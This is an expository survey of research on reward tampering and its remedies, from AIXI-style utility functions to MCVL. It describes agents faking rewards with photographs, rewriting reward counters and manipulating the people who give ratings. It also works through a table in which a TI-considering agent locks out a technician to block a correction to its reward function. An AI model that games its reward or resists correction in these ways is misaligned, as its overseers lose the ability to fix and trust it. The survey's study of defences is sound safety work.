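In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a version of AIXI that can maximise any continuous utility function over histories, and its percepts need not include rewards. They prove that an optimal policy always exists. A utility function is continuous if events far enough in the future have an arbitrarily small effect on its value. A count of sorted items can meet this condition if it discounts later items. A function that returns 1 if no bottle ever breaks and 0 otherwise doesn't, because the first break could come after any number of steps.

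The theory also covers histories that end early. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter let the designer assign a utility to each history that ends early. Alternatively, they treat the missing probability as ignorance and assume the worst continuation. Suppose the machine has sorted four items and has a 90% chance of finishing with ten, with the other 10% of the probability missing. If the designer assigns a utility of 4 to a history that ends at four items, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. If the missing probability means ignorance, and in the worst continuation the bins tip over and nothing stays sorted, the value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. The two interpretations agree for ordinary reward sums when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst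 continuation then adds nothing.

Wyeth and Hutter state that their framework covers the earlier proposals of Mennen and Hibbard. The average $\bar u(h)$ shows how this works for Mennen's agent over a finite lifetime. Over an infinite lifetime, $\bar u$ may not be continuous, because later percepts can keep overturning the agent's conclusions about which program is true. The framework lets the owner choose from a very wide range of functions, but she still has to find one that tracks sorted glass.

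### Finding "sorted item" in the model

In Hibbard's account, designers must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't refer to the model's variables. This hardly matters for chess, because they can program the complete model in advance. He considers a model-based utility function impossible for an environment they know nothing about. The physical world falls between these cases, and designers can supply specifications for it, such as text descriptions, images, sounds or tables of numbers. The agent then looks for structures in its model that match them. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching.

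It might also find the wrong match. Suppose the owner supplies 1,000 photographs of bottles in the right bins. The learned model might contain one structure for bottles and another for the pictures a camera in the hall would record, and both would fit all 1,000 photographs. If the agent chose the second, it would value pictures of bottles. It might then put a photograph in front of the camera, as a reward agent would, and it would protect this goal as firmly as any other.

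The owner might not notice the mistake by looking at the model. Everitt and Hutter point out that the utility function has to work with the agent's internal representation of the world, so writing one by hand may be very hard if that representation is opaque, as in a neural network. Hibbard expects the difficulty to grow as AI systems learn more complex models. Engineers designed most of the model in a self-driving car of the early 2010s, so they could specify that the car should wait for a cyclist before turning right. They couldn't write such detailed safeguards into a learned model of human society that no person could understand.

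Hibbard offers the partial reply that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. In his example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. A capable agent therefore has strong reasons to get its model right. But an accurate model doesn't solve the matching problem, because it could predict every percept perfectly and still have no part that corresponds to a bottle, or have several that nearly do.

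### When a finer model replaces the old one

Even a correct match can fail when the agent improves its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "ontology" for an agent's model of the world and the states and objects in it. The agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its goal is no longer well defined. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. It then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and might not appear at all.

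AIXI avoids this problem because its goal refers only to percepts, and the possible sequences of percepts stay the same whichever model the agent adopts. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. A goal about the world does not invite this tampering, but it does not survive a change of model.

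De Blanc tested a way of translating goals on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places.

His method constructs a map $\phi$, which gives the probability that each place in the new model corresponds to each place in the old one. The utility of a new place $s'$ is then the average utility of its old counterparts:

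$$u_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, u_{\text{old}}(s)$$

To find $\phi$, a search program builds a second map in the other direction and adjusts both maps until each model predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. The search can get stuck on poor solutions, so de Blanc ran it ten times and kept the best result.

| Place in the new model | Counterpart in the old model | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the third place from the left |
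|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

After the change, the agent still pursues its original goal and walks to the right end of the longer corridor. The last column applies the same map to a different goal. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent at the third place from the left because there is a power socket there. The map matches places by how the agent moves and what it sees, so it matches the old third place to the new fourth place, since each is one step from the right end. The agent would therefore walk past the socket to the fourth place. That would be correct if the designer had meant "one step from the right end", but neither model includes her reason for choosing the third place, so comparing the models can't show which place she meant.

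De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation to use on large ones. He presented it as a way to start discussion of the question.

### The glider problem

Yudkowsky proposed a test case in which the designer knows exactly how the universe works but the agent has to find out. The universe is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a fixed rule updates each cell according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. The task is to specify an agent with unlimited computing power that acts to produce gliders, while leaving its predictive programs free to represent the universe in any way. Yudkowsky called this an unsolved problem and only the first nontrivial step towards giving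 an AIXI-like agent goals about the world.

AIXI's programs only have to print the right percepts, so they can represent the same universe in different ways. One program might store the grid cell by cell, and the utility function could find gliders in it by scanning for the five-cell pattern. Another might keep a list of gliders with their positions and directions, and work out the cells only when the agent looks at them. In a universe with three gliders, the scan would find three in the first program and none in the second. A third program might contain pictures of gliders that it never uses, and the scan would count those too. Yudkowsky complains that AIXI's users have no idea what its programs' representations refer to. They can make it optimise any function of its sense data, but not a quality of the external universe.

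Mennen's formula has a term for such a goal, $u$, but his claim that it removes the danger of wireheading assumes that $u$ can already identify what happens inside an arbitrary program. Yudkowsky considered that problem unsolved. A machine with such a $u$ gains nothing from a false counter, but if $u$ identifies something else instead, the machine will pursue that.

The agent's goal therefore still refers to something the owner did not intend, but that thing is now in the model instead of the counter. This is still an improvement for her, because a reward agent has a motive to seize the counter even if she builds everything as she intended, while a utility agent goes wrong in this way only if its utility function picks out the wrong thing.

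The effect of a wrong match depends partly on how the function is scaled. Suppose a value learner assigns a 90% probability to its goal being bottles in bins and 10% to its goal being pictures of them. Sorting six items in view of the camera is worth 6 on either reading. Printing a sheet that shows 100 bottles has an expected value of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so the machine prints, even though it assigns a 90% probability to the sheet being worthless. If the owner caps both functions at ten items a step, the sheet's expected value falls to 1, and the machine keeps sorting unless it assigns the picture reading a probability above 60%.

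## Designs that remove the incentive to tamper with reward

A utility function over a world model requires the owner to specify what counts as a sorted item, perhaps before the machine has learned what a bottle is. A reward signal is easier to supply, because she can reward good work without being able to define it. Several designs therefore keep the signal but change how the machine uses it, so that the machine no longer benefits from a false reading.

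### Reward as evidence about a utility function

Everitt and Hutter proposed value reinforcement learning in 2016. It is a kind of value learning in which the machine assumes that its owner has a true utility function and uses rewards to learn that function. The owner looks at the current state and issues an inner reward equal to that state's true utility. The machine sees only the observed reward, which differs from the inner reward if something has interfered with the signal.

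The machine has two sets of beliefs. $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that it will observe reward $r$ in state $s$, whether or not the signal is honest there. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, and it implies a probability $C(r \mid s)$ that state $s$ deserves the reward $r$. The value of an action is

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid a) \sum_{r} B(r \mid s) \sum_{u} u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r).$$

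Suppose the sorting machine assigns 90% probability to a utility function that scores sorted items and 10% to one that gives 1 for a quiet hall and 0 for a busy one. Sorting six items scores 0.6 under the first function and 0 under the second, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.54. But the machine could stand still and write 1 to the counter. It would then observe a reward of 1 in a quiet hall, which only the second function can explain. It would conclude that its owner wanted quiet and value the result at 1.

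Treating reward as evidence doesn't by itself remove the incentive to tamper with it. Everitt and Hutter show that this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would, because a reward of $r$ rules out every utility function except those that assign $r$ to the present state.

Their remedy is a constraint. The machine may take an action only if, in every state that might result,

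$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r.$$

If the machine stands still and writes to the counter, it is certain to observe a reward of 1, but it thinks there is only a 10% chance that a quiet hall deserves 1. Because the two probabilities differ, the constraint rules the action out. The machine can stand still without writing to the counter, but this is worth only 0.1, so it sorts instead. If it then receives a reward of 0.6, it learns that the first function was right.

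Everitt and Hutter prove that for the permitted actions, the value reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the quantity the machine maximizes, so the machine gains nothing by changing it. The proof relies on the constraint, which keeps the machine's expected belief about the utility function the same before and after the action. The machine can still learn from the reward that arrives. In the paper's analogy, deciding to look inside the fridge shouldn't tell you whether there is milk, but seeing milk should.

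They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four settings of the reward signal. The settings left the reward alone, reversed its sign, or fixed it at −3 or 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the signal fixed at 3. The constrained agent considered ten possible utility functions, and under most parameter settings its constraint allowed only states with an unaltered signal. The experiment is more a check of the algebra than a test of the design, because the agent could go directly to any state and knew what each setting did.

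The result depends most on the assumption that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the signal is honest. The designers could try to ensure this by choosing a few states they know to be honest and solving for the $C$ that matches the machine's predictions there. In the experiment, two well-chosen states were enough. With a richer set of functions, the honest states might not determine $C$. For example, a function that counts bottles in the bins and one that counts bottles in the sensor's view would predict the same rewards in every honest state the owner is likely to choose.

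The constraint gives some protection even then. Suppose $C$ assigns half its weight to each of these functions, and the machine considers putting a photograph in front of the sensor while the bins are empty. The machine is certain it would receive a reward of 1 but gives only a 50% chance that the state would deserve that reward, so the constraint forbids using the photograph. If the designers had left out the first function and given all the weight to the second, the constraint would allow it.

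Everitt and Hutter also assume that the reward signal stays accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Their theorem shows that the agent has no motive to tamper, but it doesn't rule out accidents or tampering by other people. It also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave longer sequences as an open problem.

### When any reward might be false

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked how well any agent could do without knowing which rewards to believe. They started from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and each state has a reward. They then added a corruption function $C_s$ for each state:

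$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Here $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward and $\hat R(s)$ is the reward the agent observes. In a state where the machine holds the counter at 1, $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. The model also covers broken sensors, badly chosen reward functions and agents that misread their teachers.

The paper measures performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than it would by following the best policy for its environment. Its first result is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

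The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which every true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. Suppose the sorting machine observes a reward of 0.6 per step when it sorts and 1 when it holds the counter. In the ordinary world, the true reward is 0.6 for sorting and 0 for holding the counter. In the mirror world, it is 0.4 for sorting and 1 for holding the counter.

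| Policy for 100 steps | True reward, ordinary world | True reward, mirror world | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always sort | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Always hold the counter | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Spend half the time on each | 30 | 70 | 30 |

Each policy's two totals add up to 100, so any gain in one world is an equal loss in the other. Splitting the time halves the worst regret, and no policy can do better across both worlds. The mirror world can seem absurd to us only because we already know what the owner wants. The machine needs information that makes that world less plausible.

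Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that the designers can guarantee accurate rewards in certain safe states, such as those inside the laboratory, and that at most $q$ of the other states are corrupt. They also considered assuming that each observed reward is close to the true one, but this doesn't hold in any of their examples, since a corrupt state can show the maximum reward when its true reward is 0. They show that an agent which uses probabilities to correct for false rewards can have nearly the maximum regret, even when corruption is limited and the environment is easy to move around in.

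Everitt and colleagues investigated two ways to do better. One is to give the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in, which they call decoupled feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the machine learns the value of holding the counter only from the counter itself, while holding it. With decoupled feedback, a technician in the laboratory could tell the machine that this state is worth 0. If the machine has three reports about the state and knows that at most one can be false, any two that agree must be correct. Everitt and colleagues conclude that richer data can sometimes completely overcome systematic sensor errors. Of the methods they compared, they considered semi-supervised reinforcement learning and learning values from stories the safest, because of how feedback reaches the agent. Decoupled feedback depends on the sources not all failing together, which they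 might do if the machine could persuade the technician as easily as it could write to the counter.

The other approach is to optimise less hard. A quantilising agent chooses at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 100 plans appear to earn at least 0.6 a step, but two of them involve tampering and are truly worth 0. A maximiser picks a tampering plan because its apparent reward is highest. An agent that picks at random from the 100 has a 98% chance of avoiding tampering, so its expected true reward is at least 0.588 a step. If 60 of the plans involved tampering, that minimum would fall to 0.24. The method requires good options to be much more common than corrupt ones, and it performs somewhat worse than maximising even when no reward is false.

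*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that false rewards are "spiky", meaning roughly that they stand out from the rewards of similar states. Under this assumption, an algorithm can identify the corrupt states, and any common learning method can then find the best policy. The approach worked in two simple grid worlds. A counter that jumps from 0 to 1 while the bins stay empty might stand out in this way, but the corruption would be harder to detect if the machine could raise the counter a little at a time, through many similar states.

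### Paths from an action to a reward

The owner might not need to detect false rewards if the agent had no reason to produce them. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use causal influence diagrams to look for such reasons. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it tries to maximise, and circles for everything else. Solid arrows show what can cause what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

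The diagram for the sorting machine includes two paths:

- action → items in the bins → reward
- action → program in the counter → reward

In a causal diagram, an agent can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. The owner doesn't want the machine to gain reward by tampering with the counter's program, so she should look for a design with no arrow from that program to the rewards the machine plans for. If every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative.

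The method can show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. It also works only if the designers draw every arrow. If they forget that the arm can reach the reward wire, they may miss an incentive to tamper with it.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Tampering with the function includes interfering with the feedback used to train it, which has its own remedies.

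### Tampering with the reward function

Let $S_t$ be the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ the reward function installed at that step. At step $k$, an ordinary agent plans to maximise the first of these sums, and an agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation plans to maximise the second:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\, \Theta_k)$$

The second agent evaluates every future state by its current reward function, so it would gain nothing by reprogramming the counter to give 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues trace this way of evaluating states to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines.

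An agent's preferences may change when someone changes its reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two ways to handle it. A TI-considering agent, another name for the realistic agent, foresees how a new reward function would change its actions. A TI-ignoring agent, like the ignorant agent, plans as if its current reward function will continue to determine its actions.

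Suppose the counter gives a reward of 0.1 for any sorted item, clean or dirty, and the machine receives 0.6 a step. It has 100 steps left, and after 50 of them the owner will install a program that rewards only clean items. The machine will then spend time washing and sort four items a step, worth 0.4 under its present program. It could lock the technician out, but would lose two steps' work doing so.

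| Agent | Value of allowing the correction | Value of blocking it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 50 × 0.6 + 50 × 0.4 = 50 | 98 × 0.6 = 58.8 | Blocks it |
| TI-ignoring | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 98 × 0.6 = 58.8 | Allows it |

The TI-ignoring machine allows the correction and then starts washing, because it has a new function to follow. For the same reason, it would not try to stop a vandal from installing a worse program. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

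Their main example is a grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function rewards rocks until the agent passes a user, who corrects the error. The agent can also step on switches that change how much reward each object gives. According to the analysis, an ordinary agent sets the switches to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. A TI-considering agent avoids the user and the switches and keeps collecting rocks. A TI-ignoring agent leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds.

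Common learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Everitt and colleagues point to analyses suggesting that Q-learning, which values an action as if the best actions will follow it, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some versions of SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next, may be TI-considering.

The argument for a TI-considering agent relies on modification independence. As before, this assumption fails if a neighbouring machine can read the agent's code. It also fails if the reward function carries information about how the world will respond, because the agent might then alter the function just to see what its owner does. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to experiment in this way.

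### Tampering with the inputs

A machine that judges the future by its present reward function can still feed that function false inputs. If the function counts pulses from a sensor that detects falling bottles, the machine can raise the count by showing the sensor a photograph of falling bottles, without changing the function's code.

The incentive to tamper is weaker if the agent and its reward function share the same sensors, because tampering with them would also blind the agent. The sorting machine's planner has its own camera, so it could tamper with the reward function's sensors and still see.

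One remedy bases the reward on the agent's complete history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the job, a function can reward the agent only while its history matches that policy, so a photograph brings no reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is usually impractical, since a designer who could specify the right action for every history could program the machine to take it.

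Their other remedy, which they take from Hibbard's model-based utility functions, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs, so a photograph earns nothing while the machine believes the bins are empty. But the reward function has to match the way the machine represents its beliefs. Suppose the pair (0.9, 0.1) means a 90% chance that the bins are full. If further training reversed the order of the two numbers, the same function would start to reward empty bins. A TI-considering machine may therefore resist improvements to its predictive model or update its reward function to match, while a TI-ignoring machine has no reason to interfere with its model.

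Everitt and colleagues claim that belief-based rewards solve the problem only if the reward function can correctly tell from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it is complete. In a second version of the grid world, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its view, but it starts with clear vision and can restore it. A model trained to predict later observations therefore predicts better if it keeps track of the real diamonds. If the sorting machine could never look into the bins, tracking their contents would not improve its model's predictions.

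### Tampering with the feedback

Designers often train a reward function on people's judgments, and the agent may then try to influence those judgments. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to do so, but it also can't prepare for a correction it expects. Everitt and colleagues describe two kinds of agent that can prepare for such corrections.

A direct learner treats the intended reward function as a fixed but hidden fact and uses what people say as evidence about it. In the grid world, it goes straight to the user if it trusts the user's information. It can't change the intended reward function, so its only incentive is to make its evidence more informative. The design's weak point is the rule that connects the evidence to the reward function. The agent never observes the intended rewards, so it can't learn this rule from data, and the designers have to supply it, as they do for Dewey's value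 learner. A rule that treats every answer as true can mislead the agent.

The other kind uses the reward function that people would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. The designers no longer need a rule for interpreting feedback, but the agent has to predict accurately what would have happened. It may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case.

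Both agents may still use undesirable methods to learn what people want, such as interrogating someone by force. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining these designs with TI-ignoring planning, so that the agent doesn't resist if people decide to replace the learning process.

### Rigging what the agent learns

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) define more precisely what it means to manipulate a reward-learning process. Such a process assigns a probability to each possible reward function once the agent's history is complete. It is riggable if the agent can change the expected result by choosing different actions. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so the agent's actions can help it learn the reward function but not change it.

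Their example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 if that is the right career, and succeeding as a doctor is worth only 1. They turned this into a small grid world with money to the north and a stethoscope to the south, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it gives each career a probability of 0.5.

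Suppose both parents would say "doctor", and the agent knows this. Fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But in this process, an answer counts only once the agent hears it. Until the agent asks, the money counts for half of 10, so going straight for it appears to be worth 5 − 0.1 = 4.9. The trained agent avoided both parents and went straight for the money, and its true reward was −0.1.

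Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabeled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward according to every function the agent might learn. This never happens with processes the agent cannot rig.

An agent can still benefit from manipulating an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it will be rewarded if the other side wins. Each function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The constraint in value reinforcement learning also preserves an expected belief, but its theorem covers only one action, so it doesn't settle whether an agent could benefit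 from a similar swap over a whole game.

The proposed repair uses the same kind of imagined case as before. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write in the envelope itself. If people instead tell it to maximise the reward that someone would have written if they had never switched the agent on, its own note gives it no evidence about that reward. In the grid world, the repaired agent took whatever the mother would say as the right answer. When both parents would have said "doctor", it went directly to the stethoscope.

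Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so an uninfluenceable one needs careful specification in advance. Someone also has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the machine can apply, a problem they leave outside the paper's scope.

### Protecting the people who give the reward

An agent rewarded by people's judgments could change those people instead of doing what they wanted. Hibbard calls this "reward generator corruption" and addressed it in his 2015 paper on self-modelling agents. His agent learns a single model of the world and its own calculations of value, then chooses the next action with the highest predicted value, without searching through later actions.

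The agent calculates value by simulating people within its learned model and asking how they would rate a given history. Hibbard saw a dilemma in choosing which version of those people to ask. If the agent uses their values as they change, it can follow humanity's development, but it has an incentive to make people easier to please. Judging all its actions by values from a single moment removes that incentive. But the definition also requires the agent to update that moment as time passes, and the agent might remove this requirement because it conflicts with its present aim.

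His solution is to use people's values from just before each action and give a value of 0 to any action that raises their later ratings by changing them. Let $\delta(n)$ be the difference between how people at a later step $n$ and people before the action would rate the same history. Hibbard offers three possible tests:

- No difference may be above 0.
- The differences must not add up to more than 0.
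- The differences must not add up to more than 0 when later ones count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Suppose the machine argues with a technician about dirty glass. Compared with his earlier self, he rates the same results 0.2 lower at step one, the same at step two, and 0.1 higher at step three. The first test rejects the machine's action because the rating rises at step three. The second allows it because the differences add up to −0.1. The third counts the step-three difference three times, which gives −0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.1, so it rejects the action.

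None of these tests depends on why he changed his mind, so they can't distinguish honest teaching from manipulation. If the machine had shown him, correctly, that the recycling plant accepts dirty glass, his rating would also have risen, and the action could have received a value of 0.

The agent assigns these zeros to past actions and has to learn from them which future actions to avoid. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will generalise correctly, though he thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability that it will. He also assumes that by a certain step the agent has an accurate model, which must contain something that the designers can identify as people and their judgments.

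### Checking each lesson before learning it

Judging a change by the agent's current values was for a long time mainly a theoretical proposal. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies it to standard learning algorithms that store past experiences and train on them repeatedly. Their method, MCVL, treats each new experience as a possible change to what the agent values.

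The agent starts with training data that contains no tampering. From this it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action in each state, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. When a new experience arrives, MCVL proceeds as follows:

1. If the observed reward is close to the reward model's prediction, it stores the experience.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
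3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's present reward model and value function.
4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well, it stores the experience. If not, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

Suppose the sorting machine happens to write 1 to the counter while the bins are empty. Its reward model predicted 0, and the mismatch triggers the check. The copy that learns from this experience starts writing to the counter, which the current reward model scores at 0 a step, while the other copy keeps sorting and scores 0.6. MCVL therefore discards the experience. If the mismatch had come from a new grip that sorted eight items, the copy that learned the grip would have scored 0.8, and MCVL would have kept the experience.

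By one argument, a machine needs only one test to find out that the counter determines its reward. MCVL discards the result of that test, so the machine keeps valuing what its reward model learned from the clean data, even though the counter does control the signal.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. In one task, a robot arm is meant to reach for a target but gets a bonus of 50 if it stays in a small region for 15 steps in a row. In another, adapted from the rocks and diamonds world, a switch makes rocks give a reward of 10. The ordinary learners exploited these faults. MCVL performed about as well on the intended task as an agent trained on the true reward, and it kept improving after the initial training. In the robot tasks, it took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

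They also compared it with the common approach of penalising an agent for moving away from a policy known to be safe. In rocks and diamonds, no penalty strength in any of the ten runs ranked the ideal policy above both the safe policy and the one that exploited the switch. The comparison was less one-sided in the Absent Supervisor world, where an agent can take a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching. The result there depended mainly on how the researchers turned the agents' learned values into policies. With one method, a suitable penalty strength existed in every run, and with the other it existed in 40% or 50% of runs, depending on how they measured distance from the safe policy.

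Much of MCVL's success comes from the clean data used in its initial training. When Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after that training and removed the check on new experiences, the agent still performed as well as one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. The check made a clear difference in the Absent Supervisor world, where the frozen model was inaccurate and the agent without the check began to take the shortcut. In one simple grid world, every run succeeded with as few as 300 steps of clean training, but without any clean training MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner.

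MCVL's formal guarantee also depends on how accurate the agent's current values are. If the estimated total reward is always within $\epsilon$ of the true total, MCVL rejects any experience that would lower the true total by more than $2\epsilon$ compared with training without it. With an error of at most 5, for example, it would reject an experience that reduced the true total from 60 to 40, but might accept one that reduced it to 52. The bound applies to each experience separately, so it doesn't limit how far many small losses can add up.

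MCVL can't reject faulty behavior that the agent already values. Opryshko and colleagues give the boat in CoastRunners as an example. If the clean data had taught the agent that hitting targets is good, circling through the same three targets would score well, and MCVL would let the agent learn to do it. Changes in appearance can also make the check less reliable, as happened when the number of supervisors on the screen increased from one to ten, although the task was the same.

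Another grid world raises the problem of the photograph directly. The agent has to water tomatoes, but a bucket in one corner makes every square look like a watered tomato. MCVL prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers gave it a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. Otherwise, its reward model would have scored the false view as highly as a watered garden.

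### Where the intended meaning comes from

In the tomato world, the researchers specified how the signal related to what they wanted. The other designs also need someone to specify this, though at different points.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it must assume about the source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Value reinforcement learning | The expected belief about the utility function | The reward is honest unless the agent interferes, and the true function is among the candidates |
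| Decoupled feedback | A true reward function, separate from the observed one | Enough reports about each state come from honest sources |
| Quantilisation | A limit on how hard the agent optimises | False rewards are rare among the options that look good |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function installed when the agent chooses | The function is right, or people can still correct it |
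| Belief-based rewards | The predictive model used to judge the future | The reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly |
| Uninfluenceable learning | The facts that determine the reward function | The designers have correctly specified how those facts determine it |
| Self-modelling agents | People's values just before each action | The learned model contains accurate simulations of people |
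| MCVL | The agent's present estimate of total reward | The initial data is free of tampering and shows what the reward is for |

None of these designs determines what the reward signal is meant to represent from the signal alone. Value reinforcement learning and the corrupted-reward model are both defined using a true utility or reward function, with no account of what makes it true. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that preventing tampering doesn't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

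These designs still help the owner, because the information they require is often easier to provide than a full definition of a sorted item. She might supply a day of honest sorting, a few states she has checked herself, or a technician the machine can't reach. But if bottles and pictures of bottles always earned the same reward in everything she supplied, the machine could learn to value the pictures.

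## Whether trained systems behave like the idealised agent

Most of these designs guard against an agent that would tamper with its reward if it could. AIXI is such an agent by definition, because it chooses actions to maximise the total reward it predicts. But an engineer building a real sorting machine would probably train a neural network to control it, using the reward to adjust the network's weights.

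### Reward as a training signal

The AI researcher Alex Turner bases an objection on this difference in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's choices directly and don't plan with a learned model of the world. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, updates the network after an action like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

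$\theta$ is the network's weights, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $b$ is a running average of past rewards. If an action's reward is above the average, the update makes that action more likely in similar situations. Suppose the sorting machine's network is equally likely to choose a firm grip or a loose one. It tries the firm grip and receives a reward of 0.7, when the average is 0.6. In the simplest two-action version, with a learning rate of 1, the probability of the firm grip rises from 50% to about 51.2%. If the reward had been 0.5, it would have fallen to about 48.8%.

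The reward appears only in the rule that changes the network. The network may never receive the reward as an input or predict it. If the owner ended training and cut the reward wire, the machine would go on sorting as before.

The update also strengthens only actions the network has taken. If the untrained network had a one-in-a-million chance of writing to the counter at each step, it would have less than a 10% chance of doing so even once in 100,000 steps. The agent in AIXIjs could predict the effect of its self-modification tile, but a network without a model of its surroundings has to find such a shortcut by chance before the update can strengthen it.

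Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that training will not usually produce one. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin develops habits and aims about rubbish. If it later learns that a button delivers the reward, it can foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and neglect the rubbish, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. Hibbard gave the same reason for avoiding methamphetamine. Turner grants that an agent that presses the button by accident early in training will become more likely to press it again, and he advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the agent can foresee this effect.

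He also disputes the argument that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects for reward. Training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training room, the agent might learn to seek reward, the goal or red things, and it would score the same in each case.

Turner agrees that AIXI would maximise reward. He denies that AIXI is what real reinforcement learners become as they improve.

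### Why a trained model might seek reward anyway

One reply is that the objection covers too few algorithms. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. The reply is plainly right about a machine that searches possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward. The calculations about taking control of the counter apply directly to such a machine, to the extent that its predictions are accurate.

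The more serious reply is that language models learn from an enormous amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, including text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, and training will strengthen them if they lead to high scores. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this in 2022.

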